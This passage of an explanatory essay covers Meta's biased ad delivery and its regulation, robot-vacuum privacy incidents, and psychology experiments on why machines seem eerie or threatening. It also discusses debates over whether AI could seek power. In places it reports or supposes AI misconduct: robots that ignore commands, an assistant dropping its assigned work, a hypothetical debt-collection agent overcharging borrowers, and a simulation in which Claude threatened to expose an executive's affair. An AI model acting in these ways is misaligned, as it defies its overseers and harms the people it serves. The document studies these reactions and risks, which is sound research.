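The content of the ad had a much larger effect. With equal budgets, a bodybuilding ad went to an audience that was more than 75% male on average, and a cosmetics ad to one that was more than 90% female. Most of the difference came from the picture. When the researchers swapped the pictures partway through a run, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, although neither men nor women had noticeably changed how often they clicked.

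This suggested that software was sorting the pictures before users reacted to them. To check, the researchers made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square while the file still contained the image. When they targeted the ads at all American users, the audience was roughly 60% male for the invisible masculine pictures and roughly 45% male for the feminine ones. A program must have told the ads apart, because people could not see any difference between them.

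They then advertised eleven kinds of job, with five different pictures for each. Facebook doesn't report the race of an ad's audience, so the researchers used North Carolina's voter records to build an audience in which the white voters lived in one set of regions and the Black voters in another. They could then estimate viewers' race from Facebook's report of where people saw each ad. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience over 90% male and over 70% white, while ads for janitor jobs reached one over 65% female and over 75% Black. The audiences for housing ads also varied, from 51% Black to more than 72%.

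Ali and colleagues' findings cover only their own ads, and the viewer's race was unknown for about a tenth of views because they came from outside the chosen regions. Neither limitation could plausibly account for differences this large. The result also does not depend on a fault in the software. In another test, an ad for a list of country albums went to an audience that was 80% white, and one for hip-hop albums went to an audience that was 13% white. Most people would call that good service, but the same process becomes objectionable when the ad offers a job.

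### What courts, regulators and Meta have done since

In 2019, to settle several lawsuits, Facebook stopped advertisers from using age, gender or ZIP code to target ads for housing, jobs and credit. This limited advertisers' choices but left the ad auction as it was. The American government sued Meta over the auction in 2022. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta settled within days, paid the then-maximum penalty of $115,054, and agreed to build a corrective program for housing ads, the Variance Reduction System. The settlement put Meta under court oversight until 27 June 2026, the Justice Department announced when the two sides agreed on targets.

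The program compares the people who have seen an ad with the people who could have seen it, weighted by how many ads they usually see. If half of the second group is male but men account for 40% of the ad's views, the gap is 10 percentage points. The program then raises or lowers bids to narrow the gap. Among housing ads with at least a thousand views, Meta had to keep the gap below 10 points for gender in 91.7% of ads and for estimated race in 81%.

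Imana and colleagues tested Meta's program by running 36 pairs of identical ads, one with the program and one without. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the gap was above 10 points without the program and below 10 with it. But the program's ads reached about 10% fewer people on average, and each person cost about 12% more to reach. In some tests the program narrowed the gap by showing the ad to fewer people in both groups. These losses were avoidable, because Imana and colleagues reached more people in every group, at a lower cost, by splitting the budget between groups instead.

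The researchers also found weaknesses in the settlement. It counts views, not people, so an ad that a hundred men see once and one woman sees a hundred times would count as perfectly balanced. Meta had voluntarily extended the program to job and credit ads, but it changed the audience for those ads much less. An ad for a hair product went to an audience that was 60–65% Black without the program, 55–60% when the researchers labelled it as a job or credit ad, and 43–44% when they labelled it as housing, the only category with binding targets. Peter Romer-Friedman, a lawyer who has brought several cases against the company, told ProPublica that removing the bias was "a question of will" and had never been a matter of feasibility.

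European regulators took up the matter after the campaign group Global Witness placed job ads on Facebook, specifying only that they be shown to adults who were in the country concerned or had recently been there. Ads for mechanics went mainly to men and ads for receptionists mainly to women, according to NL Times. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, as Dotto reported for CNN. France's rights watchdog reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025 and gave Meta three months to act, according to HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. Meta rejected the French ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

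Both rulings found indirect discrimination, where a practice looks neutral but puts people with a certain characteristic at a disadvantage. The concept suits these systems because nobody has to have intended the result. An American case may test something similar. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, alleges that Meta's software steers ads for for-profit colleges towards Black users and ads for public universities towards white users. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let the case go ahead without deciding whether the allegation is true. Brookings describes the case as one of the few to concern only how the platform delivers ads, not how advertisers target them.

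### Why targeted ads feel creepy

Few users can complain about a skewed audience, because each sees only their own ads. A more familiar complaint is that ads use too much personal information. Many people suspect that their phones listen to them because they have seen, for example, an ad for tents soon after talking about camping. Pringle (2023), in *A Roomba photographed a woman on the toilet*, quotes Mhairi Aitken, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, who says that smart speakers aren't listening. She adds that they might pick up word patterns and send them to a distant developer, which some owners would consider listening.

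An advertising system could produce the tent ad without a microphone. According to the complaint that the D.C. Superior Court summarises, Meta draws on information from users themselves, their activity on its platforms, their devices, their friends and outside companies. If one of two friends looks up tents before they talk about camping, the platform could infer that the other might want one too. People are also likely to remember the ad that matched a conversation and forget the hundreds that didn't. These explanations don't prove that no app has ever recorded anyone.

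Someone who finds such an ad creepy might object to being watched, in which case they would object to the data collection even if no ad followed. They might instead object to being steered, and would do so even if they had volunteered the data. Or they might distrust the company, in which case they might accept the same ad from another firm.

The Roomba testers' reactions give a little evidence about the first and third of these, since they had all agreed to let a camera record in their homes. Igor, who works in IT for a bank, understood that people would label the videos and was comfortable with it, but he objected to security so loose that a contractor could export the data. Another tester, Greg, expected some human review but was shocked by how much there was, and blamed iRobot for a "violation of trust". Their anger was mostly about what people had done with the pictures. Aitken concludes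 similarly that what matters with AI in the home generally is "whether you trust the people behind it". But these testers had volunteered for surveillance and later contacted a journalist about what happened, so they may be less bothered than most people by being watched and more bothered by broken promises.

Their complaints aren't relevant to being steered, and Aitken's advice is less helpful there. She also says that AI "only does what you tell it to do", which is close to Lovelace's objection and has the same weakness. A user could have good reason to trust both the employer who places a job ad and the engineers who wrote the auction software, and still never see the ad.

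### Who chose the outcome

A robot vacuum visibly moves on its own, but the known harms came from people who posted pictures it took, took over its controls or left its data unprotected. The advertising system looks like a tool for selling things, but it sorted who saw job ads by sex and race when no advertiser had asked for that. Someone who judged machines by how independently they seem to act would have worried about the vacuum rather than the advertising system.

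People at Meta chose to rank ads by expected clicks, which is an obvious objection to the claim that no person selected the outcome. Whether pursuing profit this way counts as misuse is a separate dispute. But choosing a rule does not mean choosing all of its effects, and Ali and colleagues had to run experiments to find out what this rule's effects were. The objection became stronger once Meta knew about the skew and could reduce it, because leaving it in place was then a decision. The Dutch institute made roughly this criticism of the company.

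The advertising system didn't have a goal of its own either, because its designers built it to get clicks. It was misaligned with any employer who wanted applicants of every kind, because it showed job ads to the people most likely to click. Meta still had control of the system, as the drop in skew for housing ads shows. The skew lasted because it was hard to see from outside, and the people it affected couldn't notice ads they were never shown.

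## What experiments show about eeriness and threat

Most of the Roomba owners whom Sung and colleagues interviewed were fond of their vacuums and thought they had feelings. In experiments, though, people who are told that a computer can feel tend to find it creepy. To work out which features of a machine cause such reactions, psychologists give groups of people different descriptions of it and compare their answers. Some measure eeriness, and others measure perceived threat, the belief that machines endanger people's safety, jobs, resources or standing as humans. The two reactions seem to have different causes. Machines tend to seem eerie when they have feelings and threatening when they direct themselves, although the effect on threat is much smaller.

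### The uncanny valley

In 1970 Masahiro Mori, a Japanese robotics professor, warned engineers about making robots look too much like people. He suggested that people like a robot more the more human it looks, until it looks almost but not quite like a real person. At that point they find it creepy and like it much less, and they warm to it again only if the likeness becomes nearly perfect. Mori called this dip the "uncanny valley". Stein and MacDorman (2024) say in *After confronting one uncanny valley, another awaits* that he meant it as a guideline for designers, not a scientific theory. Many designers have followed it, which is partly why so many robots have stylised or childlike faces.

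Researchers have had trouble confirming the uncanny valley curve. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, a meta-analysis of 49 studies with 3,556 participants, describes earlier findings as inconclusive. Grundke, Appel and Stein (2024) point out in *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities* that hardly any robot in this research looks human enough to test whether liking recovers past the valley.

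Researchers also disagree about why an almost-human face would be creepy. *Creepy cats and strange high houses* (Diel and MacDorman, 2021) compared the predictions of nine kinds of theory with 136 people's ratings of ten kinds of stimulus. The results supported an explanation based on configural processing, which means perceiving the arrangement of features as a whole. On this view, a face with its eyes slightly too far apart is eerie because people are very good at noticing such errors, whether or not they think the face belongs to something with a mind. The main rival view is that the face is eerie because it makes the machine look as if it has a mind.

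### Gray and Wegner's experiments

Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, defended the second view and asked which part of a mind people find unnerving. They relied on earlier research in which people judged minds on two dimensions. Agency is the capacity to plan, act and exercise self-control, and experience is the capacity to sense and feel. People think adult humans have plenty of both, and robots have some agency but hardly any experience.

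In one experiment, 120 people from subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts, watched a twelve-second video of Kaspar, a robot that has helped children with autism. Some saw its lifelike face, and others saw it from behind, where only wiring and electrical parts were visible. They then rated how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The average was 1.77 for the face and 1.32 for the wiring, so even the face wasn't very disturbing. People who saw the face also thought Kaspar more capable of feeling pain and fear, but no more capable of planning or self-control. People were more unnerved the more they thought the robot could feel, but not the more they thought it could plan or control itself.

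That result doesn't show that perceived feelings caused the unease, because the face could have caused both. Gray and Wegner therefore left out the face in their second experiment, in which 45 people read about a supercomputer. One group read that it was like a normal computer but much more powerful, another that it could also feel hunger, fear and other emotions, and a third that it could act independently, plan ahead and control itself. The third experiment tested the reverse case, a human who lacks such abilities. Forty-four people saw a picture of a man and read either that he was quite normal, that he couldn't plan or make goals, or that he couldn't feel pain, pleasure or fear.

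| Average unease (1 to 5) | Computer | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.22 | 1.88 |
| Agency added to the computer, or missing from the man | 1.36 | 1.98 |
| Experience added to the computer, or missing from the man | 3.27 | 2.88 |

Gray and Wegner think people are unnerved when something violates a deep expectation about which things have feelings. People expect a man to have feelings and a computer to lack them, so they find both a man without feelings and a computer with them creepy. They write, "we are happy to have robots that do things, but not feel things".

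The experiment with the supercomputer is good evidence that a machine can be unnerving without a humanlike face. It is weaker evidence about the uncanny valley itself, since faces might still be eerie for some other reason. Gray and Wegner mention that monkeys also show the uncanny valley effect, which suggests that perceiving a mind isn't always behind it. The exact numbers are also somewhat uncertain. Only about fifteen people were given each description of the computer, and the gap between the feeling computer and the ordinary one was roughly four times the typical spread of answers within a group, which is rare in psychology.

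The description of agency may also have been too reassuring because it included self-control, which most people would want in a very powerful computer. A computer that made plans but had no self-control might have scored well above 1.36 for unease. Participants also rated only how they felt about the computer, not whether they thought it was dangerous, so a low score doesn't mean they would have trusted it with anything important.

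### Later studies of eeriness

Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues repeated the comparison in four online experiments about a new generation of robots (*The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine*, 2020). Participants again found a robot that could feel the eeriest. But they also found a robot that could plan ahead and control itself eerier than one that was merely a tool, whereas Gray and Wegner had found no significant difference. The two results are compatible. Gray and Wegner's participants rated the planning computer slightly eerier than the ordinary one, but the sample was too small to distinguish a gap of that size from chance.

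Cohen's *d*, a common measure for comparing such results, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Grundke and colleagues used Appel and colleagues' data to calculate a *d* of 1.08 for the difference in eeriness between a feeling robot and a tool. That is still large, but far below the figure implied by Gray and Wegner's averages.

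Appel and colleagues also found that the differences shrank when they told participants the robot would work in nursing. Perhaps people expect a nurse to have feelings, so a nursing robot with feelings violates fewer of their expectations. They might also see more use for feelings in that job.

In Stein and Ohler's *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind* (2017), as Digital Trends describes it, 92 people watched digital characters make small talk in virtual reality. Stein and Ohler told some of them that people controlled the characters and others that a computer did, and they also varied whether the conversation was supposedly scripted. Participants found the characters eeriest when they believed they were watching autonomous artificial intelligences. Everyone watched the same scene, so the difference can't have come from how the characters looked or behaved.

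Stein and Ohler connect this eeriness to a threat to human distinctiveness. If people regard empathy and social understanding as uniquely human, a computer that displays them makes humans seem less special. But the computer characters appeared both to act for themselves and to respond to emotion, so the experiment can't show which of the two was eerie.

Grundke and colleagues ran two experiments, with 391 German speakers and 617 Americans, comparing a robot that could think and feel with a simple tool. The difference in eeriness was greater among people who already disliked robots and smaller among people with an affinity for technology. That may help explain why the Roomba owners, who were enthusiasts, were content. Another explanation, from Gray and Wegner, is that saying a car is upset is different from believing it. An owner who calls a vacuum crazy may be half joking, and might be much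 less comfortable if the manufacturer confirmed that it really was.

### Robots that can disregard commands

Experiments on perceived threat point to a different feature of machines, their autonomy. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. They presented the robots to some participants as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as able only to follow commands. The first group rated robots in general as a greater threat to human safety, jobs and resources, and to human identity and distinctiveness. They also had more negative attitudes towards robots and were more opposed to robotics research.

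Both kinds of threat helped explain the negative attitudes and the opposition to research, but the threat to safety, jobs and resources was often the stronger influence. So these participants apparently worried more about what robots might do to them than about whether humans would remain special.

It is less clear what worried the participants about the robots, because "autonomous" in this study covered at least two senses of thinking for itself, working without direction and being able to ignore an order. A robot vacuum works without direction but can't ignore an order. If the participants were reacting only to the idea that the robots might disobey, the study shows nothing about how people feel towards machines that work alone and stop when told.

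Separating the effect of a robot's independence from that of its ability to refuse would take four groups of participants instead of two. Two groups would read about a robot that works alone, which always obeys in one version and may refuse in the other. The other two would read about a robot that needs a person to guide every movement, with or without the ability to refuse. A guided robot that can refuse would be much like a stubborn horse. If only the ability to refuse raised perceived threat, independence would matter to people mainly because they take it as a sign that the robot might disobey.

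### An assistant named Corion

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, have done the most careful work on separating self-direction from feeling. They began with three pilot studies of 374 Americans to find out what people mean by "autonomy" and "sentience". Participants associated autonomy with independence, free will, self-control and making one's own choices. They associated sentience mainly with emotions, pleasure and pain, but also with self-awareness, free will and humanlike intelligence. So the ordinary idea of sentience includes part of what people mean by autonomy.

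The researchers then ran four experiments with 2,702 other Americans, and registered their predictions in advance. Each participant read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. The autonomous Corion could turn itself on at any time and acted completely independently. When a breeze cooled the room, it switched itself on, decided to stop doing maths and read about wind and heat instead. The non-autonomous Corion stayed off until someone turned it on for a new calculation. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and remained content long afterwards, while the non-sentient one felt nothing.

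Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. Participants rated how much of a mind Corion had and answered questions about robots and AIs in general. Three questions, such as whether AIs may harm future generations, measured perceived threat on a seven-point scale. Three others measured support for bans on advanced AI.

The first experiment varied only autonomy, and the second only sentience. The last two varied both, so that Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The effects below are Cohen's *d* for the first two experiments and, for the last two, the share of the variation in people's answers that each feature accounted for, setting aside the other feature's effects.

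| Experiment | People | Feature | Perceived threat | Perceived mind | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy | *d* = 0.28 | *d* = 1.47 | No clear effect |
| 2 | 256 | Sentience | *d* = 0.32 | *d* = 2.14 | *d* = 0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | Autonomy | 1% | 14% | No clear effect |
| 3 | 741 | Sentience | No clear effect | 61% | 1%, a decrease |
| 4 | 1,451 | Autonomy | 0.3% | 11% | No clear effect |
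| 4 | 1,451 | Sentience | No clear effect | 49% | No clear effect |

Sentience had a far larger effect than autonomy on whether people saw a mind in Corion. Its average effect across all measures was also larger, with a *d* of 0.90 against 0.70. Both features made people more likely to say that AIs deserve respect and fair treatment. However, autonomy raised perceived threat more consistently, doing so in all three experiments that varied autonomy, while sentience raised it in only one of three.

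In that one experiment, sentience raised perceived threat as much as autonomy did, most likely because people who read that Corion was sentient, and nothing about its autonomy, assumed that it was autonomous too. Reading that it was sentient sharply raised their ratings of its autonomy (*d* = 1.64). In the later experiments, every participant also read whether Corion was autonomous, and sentience no longer made AI seem more threatening. Pauketat and colleagues favour this explanation, and their exploratory analysis of the fourth experiment gives it some support. They also note that ChatGPT came out between the second and third experiments, which may have changed how people reacted to the idea of a sentient AI.

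Autonomy's effect on threat is fairly consistent but small. In the first experiment, it was about half a point on the seven-point scale. In the fourth experiment, which was the largest, it only just reached statistical significance.

The size of the effect is less surprising given that participants read about a single office assistant, Corion, and then judged robots and AIs in general. Corion's only misbehavior was to stop doing its calculations and read about the weather. Someone could find that alarming and still see no reason to change their mind about other machines.

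Autonomy didn't increase support for bans in any of the experiments, whereas Złotowski and colleagues found that autonomous robots increased opposition to robotics research. One possible reason is that their robots could disregard commands. Corion changed its own goal, but nobody ordered it back to work, so participants never learned whether it would have obeyed. Złotowski and colleagues also used a video of physical robots, while Corion was an office assistant described in writing, and the studies asked different policy questions.

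Corion is autonomous in several ways. It runs unattended, chooses what to do next, and has a goal of its own, since nobody had asked it to study wind. If Corion had worked alone all night on calculations it had been given, participants might have found it no more threatening than a pocket calculator.

### How the results fit together

Eeriness and perceived threat are different reactions, so it makes sense that they have different causes. A computer that feels sad violates people's expectations, but sadness alone does not give it the power to hurt anyone. People are used to machines that act on their own, such as lifts and autopilots, so a machine that plans is not very strange, but it can do more damage than one that waits for instructions. Someone could therefore consistently find the sad computer creepier and the planning machine more dangerous.

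*Suspicious of AI?* (2025) also connects autonomy with threat. In two experiments with 400 people each, descriptions of more autonomous AI led people to believe more in conspiracies about AI. The paper also reports a repeat with about 400 people each in the United States and China. In most cases, a greater sense that AI threatened society accounted for the effect. The measure of threat included worrying that "something bad is going to happen to society" because of AI.

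But self-direction can also produce mixed feelings. In *Robocalypse?*, an experiment with 163 German students, the researchers described a robot called VIVA as either high or low in autonomy. The students felt more torn about the more autonomous version, although they didn't list more conflicting thoughts and feelings about it. The difference in how torn they felt was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for other factors. Such a robot might be both more useful and more worrying, and a survey that measures only threat would miss the usefulness.

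Some results fit the division less well. In *I, Robot: How Human Appearance and Mind Attribution Relate to the Perceived Danger of Robots*, Dutch university students rated pictures of twelve robots, some plainly mechanical, some with a humanlike body, and some hard to tell from people. In the first study that also asked about the robots' minds, with 60 students, those who saw more agency in the mechanical robots expected them to do more damage to humans and human identity (a correlation of 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match). The correlation was stronger for experience, at 0.49. Neither capacity was clearly related to expected damage for the most humanlike robots.

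If self-direction alone made machines seem threatening, a robot's apparent capacity to feel should not have mattered in this study. But the students may have assumed that a robot with feelings also had a will, as Pauketat and colleagues' participants did. "Damage" in this study also included harm to relations between people, which a robot could cause by being too lovable. A correlation among 60 students can't show which of these explanations is right.

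The two capacities may also matter more together. Pauketat and colleagues cite an experiment by Kitchens and Meier in which people found an AI with both cognitive and emotional abilities scarier than an AI with only one of them. In their own third experiment, participants found the Corion with both features more threatening than the Corion with neither or the one that was only sentient, but they didn't confirm this in their larger fourth experiment.

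Gray and Wegner asked about unease, and Pauketat and colleagues asked about harm, so the contrast between eerie and threatening machines comes mostly from comparing studies that used different scales. A more direct test would use the four descriptions of Corion and ask each participant how creepy Corion is, how dangerous it is, and how dangerous AI is in general. If the division is right, sentience would mainly raise the creepiness ratings and autonomy the danger ratings.

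### Comparing an independent machine with a malicious person

None of these experiments compared a machine that acts for itself with the same machine used by someone who means harm. Złotowski and colleagues compared independent robots with obedient ones, and Pauketat and colleagues compared an independent assistant with a passive one, so both alternatives sounded harmless. The results show that people find independence more threatening than obedience, but not whether they fear it more or less than misuse, or for different reasons.

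Participants may also have wondered why somebody built the autonomous robots and decided to let them ignore commands. *Suspicious of AI?* gives some reason to take this possibility seriously, because conspiracy theories usually involve human conspirators. If descriptions of autonomous AI make people suspect its makers, part of what looks like fear of machines may be fear of those people.

Stein and Ohler's experiment is a useful model because everyone watched the same scene and only the explanation of who controlled it changed. But it measured eeriness, and nobody in the scene meant any harm. In a version about danger, the lender's AI agent that collects overdue loans could charge 400 borrowers twice. All participants would read the same account of the charges and what they cost the borrowers, then one of four explanations.

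| Explanation | Who meant harm | Who chose the steps |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk dictated every charge to the agent | The clerk | The clerk |
| A clerk told the agent to cheat borrowers, and it worked out how | The clerk | The agent |
| The agent was supposed to collect only what borrowers owed, but came to pursue larger payments | Nobody | The agent |
| A clerk mistyped a date, so the agent ran the same charges twice | Nobody | Nobody chose the double charge |

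Comparing the two stories about a dishonest clerk would show how much the agent's independence adds to people's fear when somebody already means harm. The agent chooses the steps both when the clerk tells it to cheat and when it goes wrong by itself, so comparing those two stories would show how much human malice adds. Without the typing error as a baseline, researchers couldn't tell fear of an independent machine from annoyance at being charged twice.

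Participants should rate eeriness and perceived threat separately, and say whom they blame and what they would do about it. Someone who wanted the clerk prosecuted but was happy to keep the agent would be afraid of misuse, while someone who wanted the agent switched off in every version would be reacting to the machine. The researchers should also ask whether participants suspect a person was secretly responsible in stories where nobody was.

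The ability to stop the agent would have to be the same in every version. Otherwise, people might fear the agent that went wrong by itself only because they assume nobody can switch it off. A further experiment could vary this by telling half the participants that the lender stopped the agent at once and the other half that the lender tried and failed. If the agent seemed no worse than the clerk when the lender could stop it, but much worse when the lender couldn't, the fear would be mostly about loss of control.

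Such a study would need about 200 people per group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect as large as autonomy's in Pauketat and colleagues' first experiment. For the same chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in their fourth experiment, it would need more than a thousand per group.

Matching the stories would be harder than finding the participants. Once the police arrest the clerk, the danger from him is probably over, but an agent that went wrong by itself might do so again, and so might every other copy of it. People who rated the agent as more threatening could reasonably expect more future harm from it without having any special dread of machines. The researchers would therefore have to ask participants how likely the harm is to happen again, and check whether the agent still seems more threatening among those who gave the same answer.

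## Whether the fear projects human traits onto machines

People who imagine a machine turning on them often give it a human reason, such as a wish for power or a grudge against its owners. Some psychologists and computer scientists think this reveals where the fear comes from. On their view, people project their own motives onto machines and would be afraid whether or not the machines were dangerous. This is a debunking argument, an argument that a belief is unreliable because what causes it has no connection with whether it is true. It goes like this:

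1. People readily see intentions where there are none.
2. The intentions they fear in machines, such as domination and revenge, come from human evolution and history.
3. Machines have no such history.
4. So people's fear of machines is no evidence that machines are dangerous.

Iris Berent, a psychologist at Northeastern University, argues in the Los Angeles Times' *The real reason we're afraid of robots* that people instinctively divide the world into objects, which move only when something pushes them, and agents, who move because of what they think and want. A ball that started rolling by itself would astonish us, but a person walking to the fridge wouldn't. A Roomba fits neither category, since it is a plastic object that steers itself. According to Berent, people resolve the discomfort this causes by imagining that the machine has an immaterial mind, and then begin to worry that an obedient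 machine might rebel. She adds that the mixture of mind and matter is frightening in itself, and that people mistake this fear for a threat from the machine.

Two of these steps look doubtful. The Roomba owners whom Sung and colleagues interviewed attributed minds to their vacuums and grew fond of them, so people can see a mind in a machine without expecting it to rebel. And if people simply mistook fright for menace, they would find the eeriest machines the most threatening, but experiments suggest that eeriness and perceived threat have partly different causes. Berent concedes that her account doesn't rule out a robot rebellion.

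### Seeing intentions in moving shapes

The best-known evidence for the first premise is *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944). The researchers showed 34 students a short silent film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a circle move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door, and asked them to write down what happened. Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. Nearly all the others wrote about living beings, mostly people, who chased, fought and hid from one another. The researchers told a second group to treat the shapes as people, and this group commonly described the large triangle as a bully.

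Heider and Simmel planned every movement of the triangles in their film, so the students were right to see purposes behind those movements. Their mistake was to attribute the purposes to the triangles. Likewise, the owners of the hijacked Ecovacs vacuums encountered real malice, but it came from the intruder rather than the machines.

Some scholars of religion go further and argue that evolution made people oversensitive to signs of agency. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued in *Faces in the Clouds* (1993) that mistaking a boulder for a bear does a walker little harm, while the opposite mistake may be fatal, so it is safer to guess "bear". The psychologist Justin Barrett later proposed that the mind has a "hyperactive agency detection device", which he used to help explain belief in gods and spirits.

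That theory has lost support. It predicts that people will see more agents when they feel threatened, but Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019) tested this and found little evidence for it. Other psychologists now emphasize expectation more. For example, someone who has heard that a house is haunted is more likely to mistake a creak for a footstep. The first premise doesn't depend on the theory, because the film shows how easily people see intentions, whatever the reason. But if expectation explains much of this tendency, people may see minds in machines partly because films and advertisements have led them to expect minds there.

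The film of moving shapes is also limited as evidence about machines. People can often predict a chess program's moves by asking what would help it win, whether or not it wants anything in the human sense, but the students couldn't have predicted the next film by asking what the triangle wanted. Attributing goals to machines is therefore sometimes useful rather than mistaken, and the debunking argument depends on which goals people attribute.

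### Pinker and LeCun on the wish to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker has defended the second and third premises since *Enlightenment Now* (2018), where he wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He argues that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and that the end has to come from somewhere else. In humans it came from natural selection, which is a competition, so human intelligence came with a taste for rivalry. Engineers, in his view, don't need to build that taste into a machine. In 2022 he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination", a phrase a commenter quoted in a discussion of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*. In 2023 he complained that talk of an AI threat was "unmoored from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology" and much else, according to Marginal Revolution's *Steven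 Pinker on existential risk*.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, makes much the same case. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that intelligence doesn't create a drive for domination "any more than horns do". LeCun has since said that the cleverest people often aren't the ones who seek power, and that orangutans, though clever, have no interest in ruling each other because they are mostly solitary. In 2025 he proposed building machines whose only drive would be to carry out goals people gave them, within fixed limits that include submission to humans.

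The claim that intelligence and motives are separate is persuasive, and many people who fear advanced AI rely on it themselves, because it implies that intelligence doesn't make a machine care about people any more than it makes the machine want to dominate them. A machine with no evolved drives gets its aims from the people who build it, so the reassurance in LeCun's proposal depends on their ability to give it the aims they intend.

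Pinker returned to the subject in the autumn of 2026, after the blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. He declined, but in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) he stood by his view that most stories of AI doom are "preposterous". By then he was also arguing that intelligence isn't a single quantity of power that can grow without limit. He wrote that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

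Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that "bigger" is also imprecise, yet a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person. He recalls that in 2022 he and Pinker disagreed over whether larger language models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, and that the next model did so easily. Alexander's position has held up better, because models have kept improving across very different tasks. But Pinker could be wrong about what machines will be able to do and still be right that ability brings no wish to dominate. That question was still open in late November, when Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, introduced an interview with Pinker by asking whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power.

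### Robot rebellions as stories about slavery

The motives of fictional robots might come from human history rather than from machines. Čapek took the word "robot" from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their lord. Long before his play, Aristotle remarked in the *Politics* that if shuttles could weave by themselves, masters would have no need of slaves. In *Enslaved Minds* (2020), Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, connects fictional machine uprisings with slavery and slave revolts. On this reading, the owners in such stories want workers with human abilities but without human rights, and fear what those abilities might allow the workers to do.

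*R.U.R.* fits the reading well. It also fits Pinker's view, because Radius, who leads the revolt, is one of the robots that Gall made more like people. Čapek seems to have thought that a worker with nothing human in it would have no reason to rebel.

Still, the history of slavery does not easily support the argument that the fear is groundless, because slaveholders had good reason to fear revolt. In 1791 enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose against their owners, and in 1804 they and their allies founded Haiti. They rebelled because they suffered and wanted to be free. The comparison therefore supports the argument only if machines have nothing comparable to those grievances. That is a safe assumption for household appliances, but for current AI agents it depends mostly on whether they are sentient, which is unsettled.

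When Elon Musk presented plans for a humanoid Tesla robot in 2021, he promised that it would be friendly, weak enough for a person to overpower and slow enough to run away from. These precautions are sensible for a tool, but it is wrong to want complete control over another human being. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that the more closely a robot resembles a person, the more the wish to control it completely represents that wrong, even if only symbolically. He thinks control is more clearly good when it is a form of self-control, as it might be if the machine were in effect an extension of its user.

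Someone could accept Nyholm's objection and still keep powerful machines under firm control, by not making them look and behave like people. The objection is weakest for machines that are plainly tools, and he agrees that losing control of those is usually risky. But he identifies a real conflict, because the features that make a robot pleasant to live with, such as a face and a personality, may also make its owners uncomfortable about the controls that keep it safe.

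### Does humanlike wording create the fear?

If the fear comes from projection, describing machines in human terms should make it worse. Critics of phrases such as "the model thinks" often assume this happens. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 815 people in the United States, who answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles.

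Of these, 718 read neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, which suggest films and products. The researchers had edited each set of articles into two versions with the same content, one describing the systems in humanlike terms and the other in plain terms. For example, the humanlike version states that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version refers to "the mechanisms behind them". The other 97 read excerpts that warned of AI's dangers, including a report of simulations in which Anthropic's model Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair.

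The researchers measured fear of losing control by asking people how far they agreed with various statements, for example that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. To measure how people assign responsibility, they described harms and asked people to rank the user, the developer and the AI system from most to least responsible. In one case, a restaurant's chatbot gave a customer the wrong opening hours.

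The results are Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 7 in favour of no effect means the answers were seven times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it had an effect of the size the researchers considered plausible. They treated anything above 3 as moderate evidence and anything above 10 as strong.

| What people judged | Bayes factor in favour of wording having no effect |
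|---|---|
| Loss of human control | 7.14 |
| Responsibility of the AI system | 7.32 |
| Responsibility of the developer | 6.36 |
| Responsibility of the user | 6.67 |

The differences behind these figures are tiny. Averaged over the two technologies, humanlike wording changed answers about loss of control by roughly 0.03 of a point on a five-point scale. Every group, whatever it had read, on average held the user most responsible, then the developer, then the AI system. The examples may partly explain this ranking, since in most of them a user passed on a mistake without checking it, and none involved an AI agent acting on its own.

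Warnings had more effect. People who read them came to see AI's impact on society less favourably (a Bayes factor of more than 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (37). The evidence was inconclusive on whether warnings changed people's views about loss of control or the AI system's responsibility, and it favoured no change in how responsible they held users and developers.

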